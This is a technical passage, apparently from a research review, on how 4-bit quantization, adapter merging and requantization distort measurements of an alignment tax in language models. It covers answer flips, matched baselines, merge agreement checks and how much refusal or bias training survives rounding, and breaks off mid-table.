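It is odd that f is so close to one half, since a right answer can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer can become right only by changing to one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Small disturbances first change the answers with narrow margins. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. In the model's 4-bit bitsandbytes version, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones.

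The original model answered 63% of the questions correctly. Quantization made some of those answers wrong, which lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. It also changed some of the wrong answers, and about half of those became correct, compared with the one third expected by chance. This raised accuracy by 2.4 points, leaving a net loss of 0.8 points.

The balance between correct answers gained and lost is specific to one model, one quantizer and one test, so a small average loss doesn't guarantee that the precision effect can be ignored. On a test of 500 items with a flip rate of 10%, 50 answers change. Chance alone could easily make the gains and losses differ by seven answers, or 1.4 points, which a team would then count as part of the alignment tax or as a bonus.

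Flips are more common on harder tests and where an answer takes many steps. The 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 44.2% on GSM8K, close to the original's 43.3%, but 18.3% of its answers had flipped. On TriviaQA, fewer than 5% flipped.

Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if the test closely resembles how the model will be used. To test open conversation, they had GPT-4 grade answers on MT-Bench. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 7.4 to between 6.8 and 7.2, depending on the quantizer. Some of the smaller models scored higher after quantization, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading.

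Flips can also be uneven across social groups. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about social groups. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. Biased responses about short people fell by 14.1% in one model, and those about men rose by 18.6% in another.

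A high flip rate doesn't prove a large loss of accuracy, though. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B made by pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them. Nearly the same share of individual tokens flipped in both copies on GSM8K, yet one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Anyone measuring a precision effect should report both the flip rate and the change in accuracy.

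Some reports instead give KL divergence, which measures how far the quantized model's probabilities have moved from the original's. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added increasing amounts of noise to six models. Accuracy held while KL stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as KL rose. Felicio found a median KL of 0.108 for simple 4-bit rounding, which would fail a threshold of 0.01 for a 4-bit base. But the number of flips per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and texts, so the same flip rate could go with KL values sixteen times apart, and a threshold set on one text may be wrong for another.

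### How training changes the damage

Each of these losses applies to a single version of a model. To use one as a correction, a team also has to know whether the precision effect is the same before and after alignment training.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* quantized checkpoints from each training stage of the open model SmolLM3 to 3 bits with GPTQ and scored them on 12 benchmarks. Training on long documents reduced the damage from quantization, and a later stage that taught general reasoning increased it sharply. The damage then shrank during supervised fine-tuning and again during anchored preference optimization, the alignment step. The released model is a weighted average of the preference-trained model (90%) and a checkpoint from the reasoning stage (10%), and quantization damaged it less than either.

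For most sizes of OLMo 2, another open model family, the developers trained several copies on different data at the end of pretraining and averaged their weights. At 3 bits, the averaged model also had a lower quantization error than any of the copies. A team that blends an aligned checkpoint with an earlier one, as SmolLM3's developers did, may therefore change how much quantization affects the model as well as how the model behaves.

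These results come from 3-bit models whose developers trained all the weights, so they show that the effect of quantization can change, but they don't provide an estimate for an NF4 model with an adapter. The accuracy measure divides the lost accuracy by the original model's error rate, so a 2-point loss counts as 5% for a model with 60% accuracy and 10% for one with 80%. If a training stage lowered the starting accuracy, the same point loss would look smaller.

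Lin and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA usually lost fewer points to quantization than the base model. 4-bit AWQ lowered the base model's average over six general tests by 1.5 points and the tuned model's by 0.6. (These averages are calculated from the paper's individual scores, which don't match its printed averages.) With 3-bit GPTQ, the base model lost 6.4 points on GSM8K and the tuned model lost 2.1. With 4-bit GPTQ, the tuned model lost slightly more than the base model on code.

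Comparing Llama 2's chat and pretrained models comes closer to testing alignment itself, because Meta made the chat models from the pretrained ones with instruction tuning and RLHF. Dutta and colleagues published MMLU results for both, although they did not use them to measure an interaction. In the next table, the interaction is the number of MMLU points the chat model lost to quantization minus the number the pretrained model lost.

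| Size | 4-bit format | Loss, pretrained | Loss, chat | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | bitsandbytes | 3.18 | 1.51 | −1.67 |
| 7B | GPTQ | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 7B | AWQ | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 13B | bitsandbytes | 1.97 | 1.31 | −0.66 |
| 13B | GPTQ | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| 13B | AWQ | 1.20 | 0.15 | −1.05 |
| 70B | bitsandbytes | 0.82 | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| 70B | GPTQ | 0.54 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
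| 70B | AWQ | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Six of the nine interactions are no larger than about a third of a point in either direction and may be noise. In the three larger ones, the chat model lost less from quantization. But the size of the interaction depends on the quantizer, even for the same pair of models, so a team can't measure it with GPTQ and apply the result to NF4.

Confidence may explain part of the pattern. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that instruction tuning made Qwen2.5-7B overconfident, and an answer chosen by a wide margin is more likely to survive rounding. Hua and colleagues tested this idea with LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained one with SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, which made the model surer of the preferred answers, and another to make the model less sure which of two answers to choose. They merged each adapter and rounded the result to 4 bits.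 The model's answers flipped more often the less certain training had made it.

The experiment tested one very small model only on questions about social bias, and Hua and colleagues note that the training may have changed more than the model's confidence. But it is direct evidence about merged adapters, and it suggests that training can make a model more or less sensitive to rounding, depending on the objective. Training a model to pick one answer firmly could protect it from rounding, while training it to express doubt could make it more sensitive.

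### Why one standard correction fails

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model shows what can go wrong when a team subtracts a standard quantization loss. On MMLU, the pretrained model scored 55.21% at 16 bits, and the chat model scored 52.23% in 4-bit bitsandbytes. The mismatched gap is 2.98 points. Different corrections give different taxes:

| Loss subtracted | Points | Remaining "tax" | What it measures |
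|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model's own loss | 1.97 | 1.01 | Training effect at 4 bits |
| Chat model's own loss | 1.31 | 1.67 | Training effect at 16 bits |
| NF4 range from *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.2 to 2.6 | Neither |

The first two results are both correct, and they differ by two-thirds of a point because of the interaction.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the mismatched gap is only 0.15 points, which looks like no change. But in matched comparisons, the chat model scored higher than the pretrained one, by 1.36 points at 16 bits and 3.03 at 4 bits. Subtracting 0.4 to 0.8 points from the mismatched gap would turn the apparent tax into a small gain, but would still understate the improvement by more than half.

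### Ceilings, floors and log-odds

The test's scale can also produce an interaction. A model scoring near the top gets most items right by a wide margin, and a model scoring near the bottom has few right answers to lose, so the same disturbance lowers the score less at either end than in the middle.

The log-odds scale stretches the ends. For an accuracy p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that quantization always lowers the log-odds by 0.2:

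| 16-bit accuracy | Quantized accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 45.0% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 1.7 |

If fine-tuning had raised a model from 50% to 90% on this test, it would seem to have made the model much less sensitive to quantization, even though the interaction between fine-tuning and quantization is zero on the log-odds scale.

Converting to log-odds is most useful when the two models start far apart or close to an end of the scale. This may apply to LLaDA on GSM8K, where the base model started at 69.7% and the tuned one at 78.5%. Quantizing with 3-bit GPTQ lowered the base model's score by 6.4 points and the tuned model's by 2.1, a ratio of about 3. In log-odds, the losses were 0.29 and 0.12, a ratio of about 2.4. A ceiling effect therefore explains only a little of why the tuned model lost less. For models a few points apart in the middle of the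 range, such as the two 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the conversion changes almost nothing.

Guessing scores 25% on NoCHA, because a model must judge both claims in a pair correctly. The 16-bit models averaged only about 30%, and Mekala and colleagues suspect that quantization lowered their scores little because they had little room to fall. To correct for guessing, one can replace p with (p − c)/(1 − c) before taking log-odds, where c is the score from guessing. But a score of 30% then becomes less than 7%, and log-odds are undefined for a model that scores below chance. They are also undefined on AIME when a score falls to zero. An easier test is more useful than a different scale when a model scores this close to chance.

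Log-odds are also only one possible scale. They give the right answer if rounding shifts every model by a similar amount in log-odds, but nobody has established this for quantized language models. An interaction that appears in both points and log-odds is more credible than one that appears in only one of them. If training raises the score at 4 bits but lowers it at 16, the interaction appears on every scale that preserves the order of scores, because the trained model still does better than the untrained one at 4 bits and worse at 16.

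## Loading or merging the adapter for evaluation

The same adapter gives different models depending on how a team attaches it. QLoRA trains the update Δ on the rounded weights, Q(W), so loading the adapter on the original weights, W, shifts each weight by its NF4 rounding error. In the earlier worked example, that error was six times the adapter's update. If part of Δ had been correcting for the rounding, that part now introduces an error.

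Merging an adapter into bf16 weights adds its update to the stored weights and rounds the sums to bf16. An update can vanish if it is smaller than half the gap between neighboring bf16 values. Near 0.03, half the gap is about 0.00006, so adding 0.00005 to a stored weight of 0.03003 leaves it unchanged. Adding 0.00007 raises it to 0.03015, a change 1.7 times as large as the update. Keeping the adapter unmerged avoids this rounding error because the software never adds the update to the stored weights.

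### How much of the update survives a merge

The damage from rounding to bf16 depends on the size of the updates, which can be very small. Sandha and colleagues measured them for a rank-32 adapter that improves Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 on long coding tasks. The median update was 1.5% of the gap between adjacent bf16 values, and only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed in the merge. Those weights had the largest updates relative to their size, so the merged model kept about a third of the update's overall magnitude.

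The surviving change also pointed in a different direction from the trained one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26, where 1 would mean the same direction. Whether a weight moves depends on the size of its update relative to the weight, which has little to do with how much the update matters for the model's behavior.

Merging preserves a greater share of larger updates. A merge kept 7% of the Nemotron update after five training steps and 38% by the end of training. *BYOD* (2026), which converts ordinary language models into diffusion models, used very large adapters of rank 1,024 and found broadly similar behavior before and after merging. A short safety training run at a low learning rate would probably be closer to the Nemotron case than to *BYOD*.

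Sandha's group also trained a plain LoRA adapter on the same data. After merging, it scored 63.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, against 63.3% for the base model in the same setup. An adapter trained with the rounded weights at every step scored 69.1%. The group attributes the plain adapter's lack of gain to the merge. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include a score for the unmerged plain adapter, and the higher-scoring adapter's training also imitated the serving software's 8-bit arithmetic.

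The two merged adapters kept the same share of their updates, with the same cosine similarity. A team could not have detected the 5.6-point gap between them from these weight statistics, so it has to compare the models' answers as well as their weights.

### Merged and unmerged scores for 51 checkpoints

Gupta, Zhang and Jin made such a comparison in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They tested four methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each method trains the model to keep either its output tokens, its internal activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the hinted answer the same with and without the hint. Every run trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on a 16-bit base,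 so the differences between merged and unmerged copies reflect the merge rather than a 4-bit base.

Some of their early tests used merged weights. During an audit, they decided to keep those results only if the merged and unmerged copies gave the same answer to at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and none of three headline rates differed by more than 0.02. The three rates were accuracy without a hint, how often a wrong hint of the kind used in training displaced a correct answer, and how often wrong hints of five other kinds did so.

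The researchers fixed the rule before looking at any comparisons. The first seven checkpoints all failed it, and the researchers reran their adapter results unmerged, except for one replication. Only 3 of 51 checkpoints passed. Agreement per checkpoint ranged from 92.4% (about 260 changed answers) to 99.1% (about 30).

Most of the failures seem to come from the agreement requirement. The researchers trained each variant three times with different random seeds. Averaged over seeds, merging changed a headline rate by more than 0.02 for only one method, the one that uses reinforcement learning to match answer rates. On Gemma, that method's merged and unmerged copies agreed on just 92.4% to 94.3% of prompts. The merged copies followed the trained kind of hint 3.3 percentage points more often and the other kinds 5.9 points more often. On Llama, the increases were 1.3 and 2.5 points.

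Gupta and colleagues suspect that rounding to bf16 during the merge removed part of the adapter's update, which was small and spread over many weights. Training had cut Gemma's hint-following by about 40 points on the kind of hint used in training. Merging undid about a twelfth of that improvement, and roughly a fifth of the improvement on other kinds of hint.

Merging changed accuracy less, by between −0.5 and +1.2 points across all variants, while the effects of the four methods themselves ranged from a loss of almost 5 points to a gain of almost 4. The table below gives the alignment tax each form of the adapter would produce, calculated from the study's average accuracies. A negative number is a gain.

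| Model | What the training matches | Tax, unmerged | Tax, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Output tokens | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Activations | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Attention patterns | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer rates | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Output tokens | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activations | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention patterns | 1.1 | 0.3 |
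| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer rates | −3.9 | −3.7 |

The large effects look much the same in both columns, but the small ones are less stable. Attention matching on Llama has a tax of about one point unmerged and almost none merged, and activation matching on Gemma shows a slight gain unmerged and a slight loss merged. Chance could easily account for differences this small, because the test has only 216 questions and each one changes accuracy by almost half a point. Still, a team that tested only one form would have reported its result without knowing that the other form gave a different one.

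Merging can also affect which learning rate a team chooses, and therefore which model it trains. Gupta's group selected learning rates using a score that combines accuracy and resistance to wrong hints, first with merged checkpoints and then with unmerged adapters. Two of the ten choices changed, both on Gemma. The learning rate rose from 3.16 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for activation matching and from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.58 × 10⁻⁵ for attention matching.

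The scores behind these choices were close. For activation matching, the unmerged scores were 0.559 at the old rate and 0.563 at the new one. The first selection on Gemma also used a different way of reading the model's answers, so merging may not be the only reason for the changes.

A replication in the same study used merged weights because the original evaluation software did. In the original researchers' logs, answer-rate matching had cut the rate at which hints changed answers from 65% to about 14%. In the replication, the rate fell only to 36%. Gupta's group lists merging as one possible cause of the difference, along with random variation in a short training run and different training software. Merging is unlikely to explain the whole 22-point gap, because the largest average shift they measured elsewhere was 5.9 points.

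### A tax measured entirely in NF4

Gupta's group kept the base model fixed and varied the merge. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) kept the adapter separate and took some measurements on two versions of the base model.

Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B to work with company filings, first training a QLoRA adapter on 862 example conversations. Yuan then trained the same adapter further with a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens and adds a term to keep the preferred answers likely. The preference data had 647 pairs. In the 447 style pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis and the rejected answer was a shortened copy without its numbers and dates. In the other 200 pairs, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

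Yuan ran the preference stage with eight seeds and tested each final model on three tasks with 160 items each. For extraction, the model must give the company, section and date of a filing; for json, it must write a correctly formed tool call; and for router, it must choose one of five labels to describe a query.

| Task | Accuracy before preference training | Accuracy after | Change in points | 90% interval across seeds |
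|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 |
| json | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 |
| Router | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 |

Both the baseline and the final models generated their answers in NF4. This is a matched comparison, B₄ − A₄ in the earlier notation, so a precision mismatch can't explain the 30-point loss on router. The loss appeared in every run and ranged from 17 to 45 points. Since the baseline already included the adapter from the first stage, the figures measure only the effect of preference training.

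The matched baseline mattered more for extraction. The change in extraction was −0.55 points, small enough to pass an equivalence test Yuan had specified in advance. With a 16-bit baseline, an ordinary 4-bit precision effect of a point or two could have made that change look like a noticeable tax.

The comparison gives the tax at 4 bits and leaves open what it would be at 16. Yuan did not measure task accuracy at 16 bits. What Yuan did measure there was the reward margin, which shows how strongly DPO has separated preferred answers from rejected ones. For an answer y with |y| tokens, the implied reward is

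r(y) = [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] / |y|

where π is the probability under the trained model and π_ref the probability under the model before preference training. The margin is

m = 0.5 × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]

Yuan calculated margins for the same adapters on the NF4 base and on the original weights in fp16, a 16-bit format with more precision than bf16 but a narrower range.

| Training pairs | Margin in NF4 | Margin in fp16 | Ratio |
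|---|---|---|---|
| All 549 | 7.12 | 2.95 | 2.4 |
| Style (378) | 8.12 | 2.47 | 3.3 |
| Tool choice (171) | 4.92 | 4.02 | 1.2 |

Training seems to have separated the style pairs more strongly than the tool pairs when the model is evaluated in NF4, but the order reverses in fp16. On held-out pairs, the style margin was 3.4 times as large in NF4 as in fp16. Each margin compares the trained model with a reference at the same precision, so a precision effect common to both would cancel, and the gap is an interaction between training and precision.

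This interaction grew during training. Averaged over seeds, the held-out style margin at the first checkpoint (after 24 to 30 steps) was 0.78 in NF4 and 0.67 in fp16. Between the last two checkpoints, it rose from 5.4 to 7.9 in NF4 but fell from 2.4 to 2.3 in fp16. Later training may have relied more and more on details of the rounded weights, but Yuan did not isolate a cause. The hardware also differed, with NF4 measured on an Nvidia GPU and fp16 on an Apple computer.

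Such a gap need not affect accuracy, because nearly all of it comes from the rejected style answers, which the model would be very unlikely to write at either precision. On a geometric average, preference training made each token of those answers about 11 million times less likely in NF4 and about 140 times less likely in fp16. A team that monitors training by its reward margins should still calculate all of them at one precision.

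Yuan also tracked the log-probability of correct answers on the test items. In fp16, it fell by 0.15 per token on extraction, 1.04 on json and 1.47 on router. In NF4, it fell by 0.008, 0.22 and 1.59. However, the fp16 figures start before preference training and the NF4 figures start at step 20, because Yuan had no NF4 log-probabilities for the starting model. By step 20, accuracy had already dropped by 8.6 points on router and 6.9 on json. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the fp16 and NF4 figures comes from precision.

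Yuan has released the 40 saved adapters and the test items, so other researchers could measure how accurate the trained models are at 16 bits. To calculate the full 16-bit tax, they would also need the accuracy of the model before preference training.

### Which form to evaluate

Teams release adapters either merged into the base model or separate from it. Merging makes a model faster to run. *EpiLoRA* (2026), which presents a faster way to serve adapters, found that one separate rank-64 adapter slowed Qwen3-8B by 16% on a bf16 base and 43% on an NVFP4 base when the model handled one request at a time. But keeping adapters separate lets a provider serve many of them from one copy of the base. Which form to test therefore depends on what the score is for.

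| Purpose | Aligned model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what a QLoRA run did to the model | Unmerged adapter on the 4-bit base | The same 4-bit base without the new training |
| Publish a score with a merged 16-bit file | The saved file, reloaded from disk | The weights that the team merged into, original or dequantized |
| Publish a score with a separate adapter | The adapter on the base and software that users will run | The same base in the same software |
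| Choose a learning rate or checkpoint | The form that the team will release | The matching baseline, in the same form throughout |
| Repeat a published result | The form that the original researchers tested | Their baseline, scored again |

A merged file needs a further test if someone will quantize it again, because Li and colleagues found that rounding an adapter into 4-bit weights can bring the model close to its untrained score.

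For the first purpose, the team can often get the baseline by switching the adapter off. This doesn't work for a run like Yuan's, in which preference training continued with an existing adapter. Switching that adapter off would remove both training stages, so the measured tax would include the first stage's effect. The baseline for such a run is the 4-bit base with a copy of the adapter saved before preference training.

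An unmerged adapter can also lose some of its effect. Sandha and colleagues found that when a small model was served in bf16, its unmerged adapter had only 0.4 to 0.5 times its proper strength. The software rounded the base layer's output to bf16, added the adapter's small contribution and rounded again. The serving software also skipped 80 of the 232 matrices covered by another adapter, and gave no error. A model that is missing much of its alignment training will probably show little alignment tax.

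A few checks can catch such failures before the full test. With the adapter switched off, the model should give the same outputs as the base model in the same software. With it on, the outputs should change, and the number of adapted matrices should match the number in the adapter file. The team can also run a few prompts through both the training and serving software and compare the next-token probabilities, which is the check most likely to reveal an adapter running at half strength.

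Another team can repeat the comparison only if the evaluator records:

- the exact base checkpoint, and whether the adapter ran on its original or 4-bit weights
- the quantizer's settings, including the format it uses for multiplication
- the adapter's rank, its α, the number of matrices it covers and a hash of its file
- for a merged model, which weights the team merged into and the number formats of the sum and of the saved file
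- the hardware and the version of each software library
- the answer to every test item, as well as the total score

In Yuan's study, file hashes confirm that all eight runs began from the same adapter. But Yuan installed bitsandbytes without pinning its version and did not record which version the runs used. The saved configuration files also list default settings, some of which the training program overrode, so anyone relying on those files could get the number of training steps wrong. Recording the values the program actually uses avoids this problem.

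### Checking agreement between the two forms

Before using scores from one form to describe the other, a team should measure how often the two give the same answer. The procedure of Gupta and colleagues is a good template, with a few additions.

1. Choose test items that cover both capabilities and the behavior that the alignment training targets. The answer-rate method shows why both matter, since merging changed its hint-following much more than its accuracy.
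2. Write down the minimum agreement, the largest acceptable change in each main score, and what will happen if the model fails.
3. Run the unmerged model twice with identical settings. If it agrees with itself on only 98.5% of items, a merged copy can't reasonably be held to 99%.
4. Merge the adapter, save the model, reload it and run the same prompts. Use greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, so that random sampling doesn't add differences.
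5. Compare the final answers, and count separately how many went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Check the program that reads the answers by hand first, since both studies found errors in their own scoring.

Both copies in this check should use the same base weights. If a team compares an adapter on the 4-bit base with a merge into the original weights, the disagreement includes the effects of both changing the base and merging. The team can separate these effects by also running the unmerged adapter on the original weights.

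The agreement rate limits how far accuracy can move. An item's score can change only if its answer does, so on any one set of items

|merged accuracy − unmerged accuracy| ≤ 1 − agreement

With 99% agreement, the two accuracies can't differ by more than one point. With 92.4%, they could differ by up to 7.6 points, although gains and losses usually partly cancel. This limit applies only to the whole test set, so a team that reports accuracy on one part of it should calculate agreement for that part too.

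The team can therefore base the threshold on the smallest tax that would change its decision. If that is one point, it needs at least about 99% agreement to substitute one form for the other without scoring both. If it is five points, 95% is enough. The check is less reliable with few items. With 200 items, a 99% rule allows two changed answers, and a merge with a true change rate of 2% would pass almost a quarter of the time. With 3,406 items, it would almost never pass.

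A threshold that suits multiple-choice questions may be too strict for long answers. The models in the consistency-training study mostly had to give a single letter. In a mathematics solution of several hundred tokens, one early change can alter everything that follows, so even a harmless merge may change more than 1% of final answers. For long answers, the team can set the threshold perhaps one or two percentage points above the disagreement between the two unmerged runs. It should still do this before it sees any merged results.

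If the check fails, the merged and unmerged models need separate scores, but the merged model isn't necessarily worse. Gupta's group went back to unmerged adapters to study what training had done. A team that plans to release the merged file should report the merged scores, even if the unmerged ones look better.

If the two forms agree much less than expected, the team can merge again in 32-bit format, where values near 0.03 are about two billionths apart, and run both forms with 32-bit arithmetic. If they now agree, bf16 rounding is the likely cause. If they still disagree, the merge probably contains a mistake, such as the wrong base checkpoint, a missing α/r factor or matrices that the merging software skipped.

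## Testing a requantized release

A team that rounds its merged model to 4 bits for distribution creates another model, which needs its own score and baseline. The fair baseline is the unaligned model converted to the same format by the same steps. A shared "4-bit" label doesn't guarantee that the steps match, because teams make several choices between the merge and the finished file.

### From merged model to 4-bit file

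The number of bits per weight is a poor guide to how a build will behave. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, converted three small chat models to several formats and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. In one test, each build continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, taken from a copy of the model with its refusals removed. Two builds of Qwen2.5-3B used 5.00 bits per weight. The one made with Apple's MLX software continued into harmful content 4.1 points more often than the 16-bit model. The other, in the GGUF format Q4_K_M, showed no such shift.

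Quantization tools can also produce different results within one format. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li and colleagues made six NVFP4 versions of the same merged Llama model, some with their own code and some with published tools, and no two were identical. Versions made with the same rounding rule scored within 0.2 points of each other. But Hugging Face's convention for quantizing a model as it loads gave 91.59% on a test of bank customers' questions, against 92.63% for the reference version. A team that used the base developer's official 4-bit file as its baseline could mistake a difference like this for a one-point alignment tax.

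GPTQ and AWQ also require a choice of calibration text. Chat-formatted text resembles an aligned model's usual input, so it may suit that model better than it suits an unaligned baseline. Calibration is harder for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. Li and colleagues note that a limited sample can't fully cover every expert. Alignment training may also change which experts the sample reaches.

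Many tools leave some layers at 16 bits, often including the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. Masud and Shefa never trained this layer in their panda experiment, but rounding it alone to 3 bits lowered the trained models' panda probability from 53–56% to 41–42%, while the base model's stayed near 17%. Some methods, such as the one *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes, choose which weights to leave unrounded based on the model's behavior. They may therefore leave different weights unrounded in the aligned model than in the baseline.

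### Building the matched baseline

The safest method is to write the whole conversion as one script and run it on both models.

| Step | How the baseline can differ | Matched choice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The release starts from dequantized 4-bit weights and the baseline from the original bf16 weights | The same starting weights for both |
| Format and tool | The baseline is an official file made with other software | One tool, version, block size and rounding rule |
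| Calibration | The sample text differs, or the tool reuses one model's measurements for the other | The same text, with fresh measurements on each model |
| Unrounded layers | An automatic recipe picks different layers for each model | One fixed list |
| Activations | Only one file also rounds the numbers passing between layers | The same setting for both |

For the baseline, the team can give the script an adapter whose update is zero, so that the unaligned model goes through the same merging and rounding as the aligned one. If the base is already in the release format, merging and rounding should leave it unchanged. When Li and colleagues put the untrained gpt-oss-120B through their conversion, none of its 4-bit codes changed.

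The team should still check that both files work before comparing them. Kaya's GPTQ conversion of Qwen2.5-3B failed so badly that Kaya excluded it, although the method worked on Llama-3.2-3B. If only one of the two files breaks like this, the comparison measures a conversion failure.

If the calibration text or the list of protected layers seems to favor one model, the team can convert both models again with another reasonable choice. If the measured tax changes sign between the two choices, it is too small for this test to resolve.

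### Why rounding can restore the base model

Even with a sound baseline, the result can be misleadingly good if the conversion has removed the training. Li and colleagues found this when they trained adapters on ready-made 4-bit models. They dequantized the weights, added the adapter's update and rounded the sum to the nearest value in the original format. The table gives accuracy before training, with the unmerged adapter and after this merge. In Banking77 and CLINC150, the model has to identify what a user wants, and in AGNews, the topic of a news story.

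| Model and format | Test | Untrained | Unmerged adapter | Merged and rounded | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 49.2% | 93.0% | 55.6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | CLINC150 | 60.1% | 97.7% | 68.4% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | AGNews | 76.3% | 93.7% | 80.4% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 69.6% | 92.8% | 69.5% | None |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 73.9% | 91.7% | 90.9% | 96% |
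| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 60.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 94% |

The losses on the NVFP4 models occur because the base weights already sit exactly on values the format can store, so requantizing rounds small updates away. NVFP4 stores each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, times a scale shared by 16 weights. Suppose the scale is 0.01 and a weight is stored as 3, which makes it 0.03. The nearest other values are 0.02 and 0.04. An update of 0.0005 makes the weight 0.0305, which rounds back to 0.03. Only an update larger than 0.005 would change the stored value. In a sample of Llama's matrices, the median update was less than 2% of the size needed, so nearly every weight returned to its old value.

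Weights that start from the original 16-bit model behave differently, because they lie scattered between the 4-bit levels. If the levels are 0.01 apart and the weights are spread evenly, an update of 0.0005 pushes about 5% of them over a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by 0.01, so rounding adds a lot of noise but leaves the average change at 0.0005.

This probably explains why Masud and Shefa got such a different result. They merged their adapters into the original bf16 weights before quantizing, then compared the quantized trained model with the quantized base. More than 99% of the update survived along its original direction. That measure excludes errors in all other directions, so the update could score this high even though the panda preference changed so much.

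Li and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned at 16 bits, merged and then quantized would suffer the same loss as their own merges, but they did not measure this. Their explanation depends on the base model's weights already being at 4-bit quantization levels, so it shouldn't apply to a merge into the original 16-bit weights. For a QLoRA team, merging into the original weights gives the update a better chance of surviving requantization, but the adapter wasn't trained with those weights.

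The two MXFP4 models kept most of their training because their block scales can change only by factors of two. A small update to the largest weight in a block can double the scale. Values that were 0.5 or 1.5 times the old scale then lie exactly halfway between two new levels, so even a tiny update can determine which way they round. On gpt-oss-120B, the scale changed in 30.2% of blocks. Li and colleagues applied the merge to only those blocks and got 89.6% on AGNews, close to the 89.4% from the full merge. Applying it to only the other blocks gave 74.7%, compared with 74.6% for the untrained model.

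A quantizer that reproduces the merged weights more accurately can be worse at preserving the training. When Li and colleagues searched for the scales with the smallest rounding error, gpt-oss kept only 3% to 9% of its gain on the three classification tests. The update was so small that the most accurate 4-bit copy of the merged weights was usually the base weights. GPTQ did much better, keeping 91% to 98% of the gain on the six NVFP4 classification tests. As it rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors, so small updates can add up until a weight moves to another level.

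The explanation isn't quite complete. Judging by the weights, rounding should have erased almost everything from the Llama adapters, yet the merged models kept 15% to 24% of their gains. Li and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

### When a missing tax means missing training

None of these tests involved alignment training, but the arithmetic would be the same for a refusal adapter. A release that has reverted to the base model will show almost no alignment tax, so the team also has to test for the trained behavior in the same file.

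A ratio expresses how much of that behavior is left. Let A and B be the aligned model's and the baseline's scores on a test of the trained behavior, with "unmerged" for the adapter on its training base and "release" for the finished files:

Retention = (A_release − B_release) / (A_unmerged − B_unmerged)

Suppose the 4-bit base refuses 40% of harmful requests and the unmerged adapter raises this to 90%. After requantization, the baseline refuses 42% and the aligned model 47%. Retention is (47 − 42)/(90 − 40), or 10%. If the tax on a knowledge test also fell from 1.2 points to 0.1, it probably fell because most of the alignment was lost.

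The ratio becomes unstable when training had little effect. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, training raised Qwen3-30B's score by only 2.6 points, and the GPTQ version had a retention of 170%. In such cases the four scores are more informative than the ratio. The team should also include harmless requests, since a damaged model might refuse more requests of every kind.

### Bias and hidden preferences after quantization

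Even when quantization preserves an update on average, it can change the behavior the update trained. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three instruction-tuned models at five precisions on 12,148 questions about social groups. The questions come from BBQ, a bias benchmark, and never include enough information to answer them, so the correct choice is always "unknown". They ran every question five times with some random sampling. They then took the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer and counted those on which the quantized model chose it at least once.

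| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
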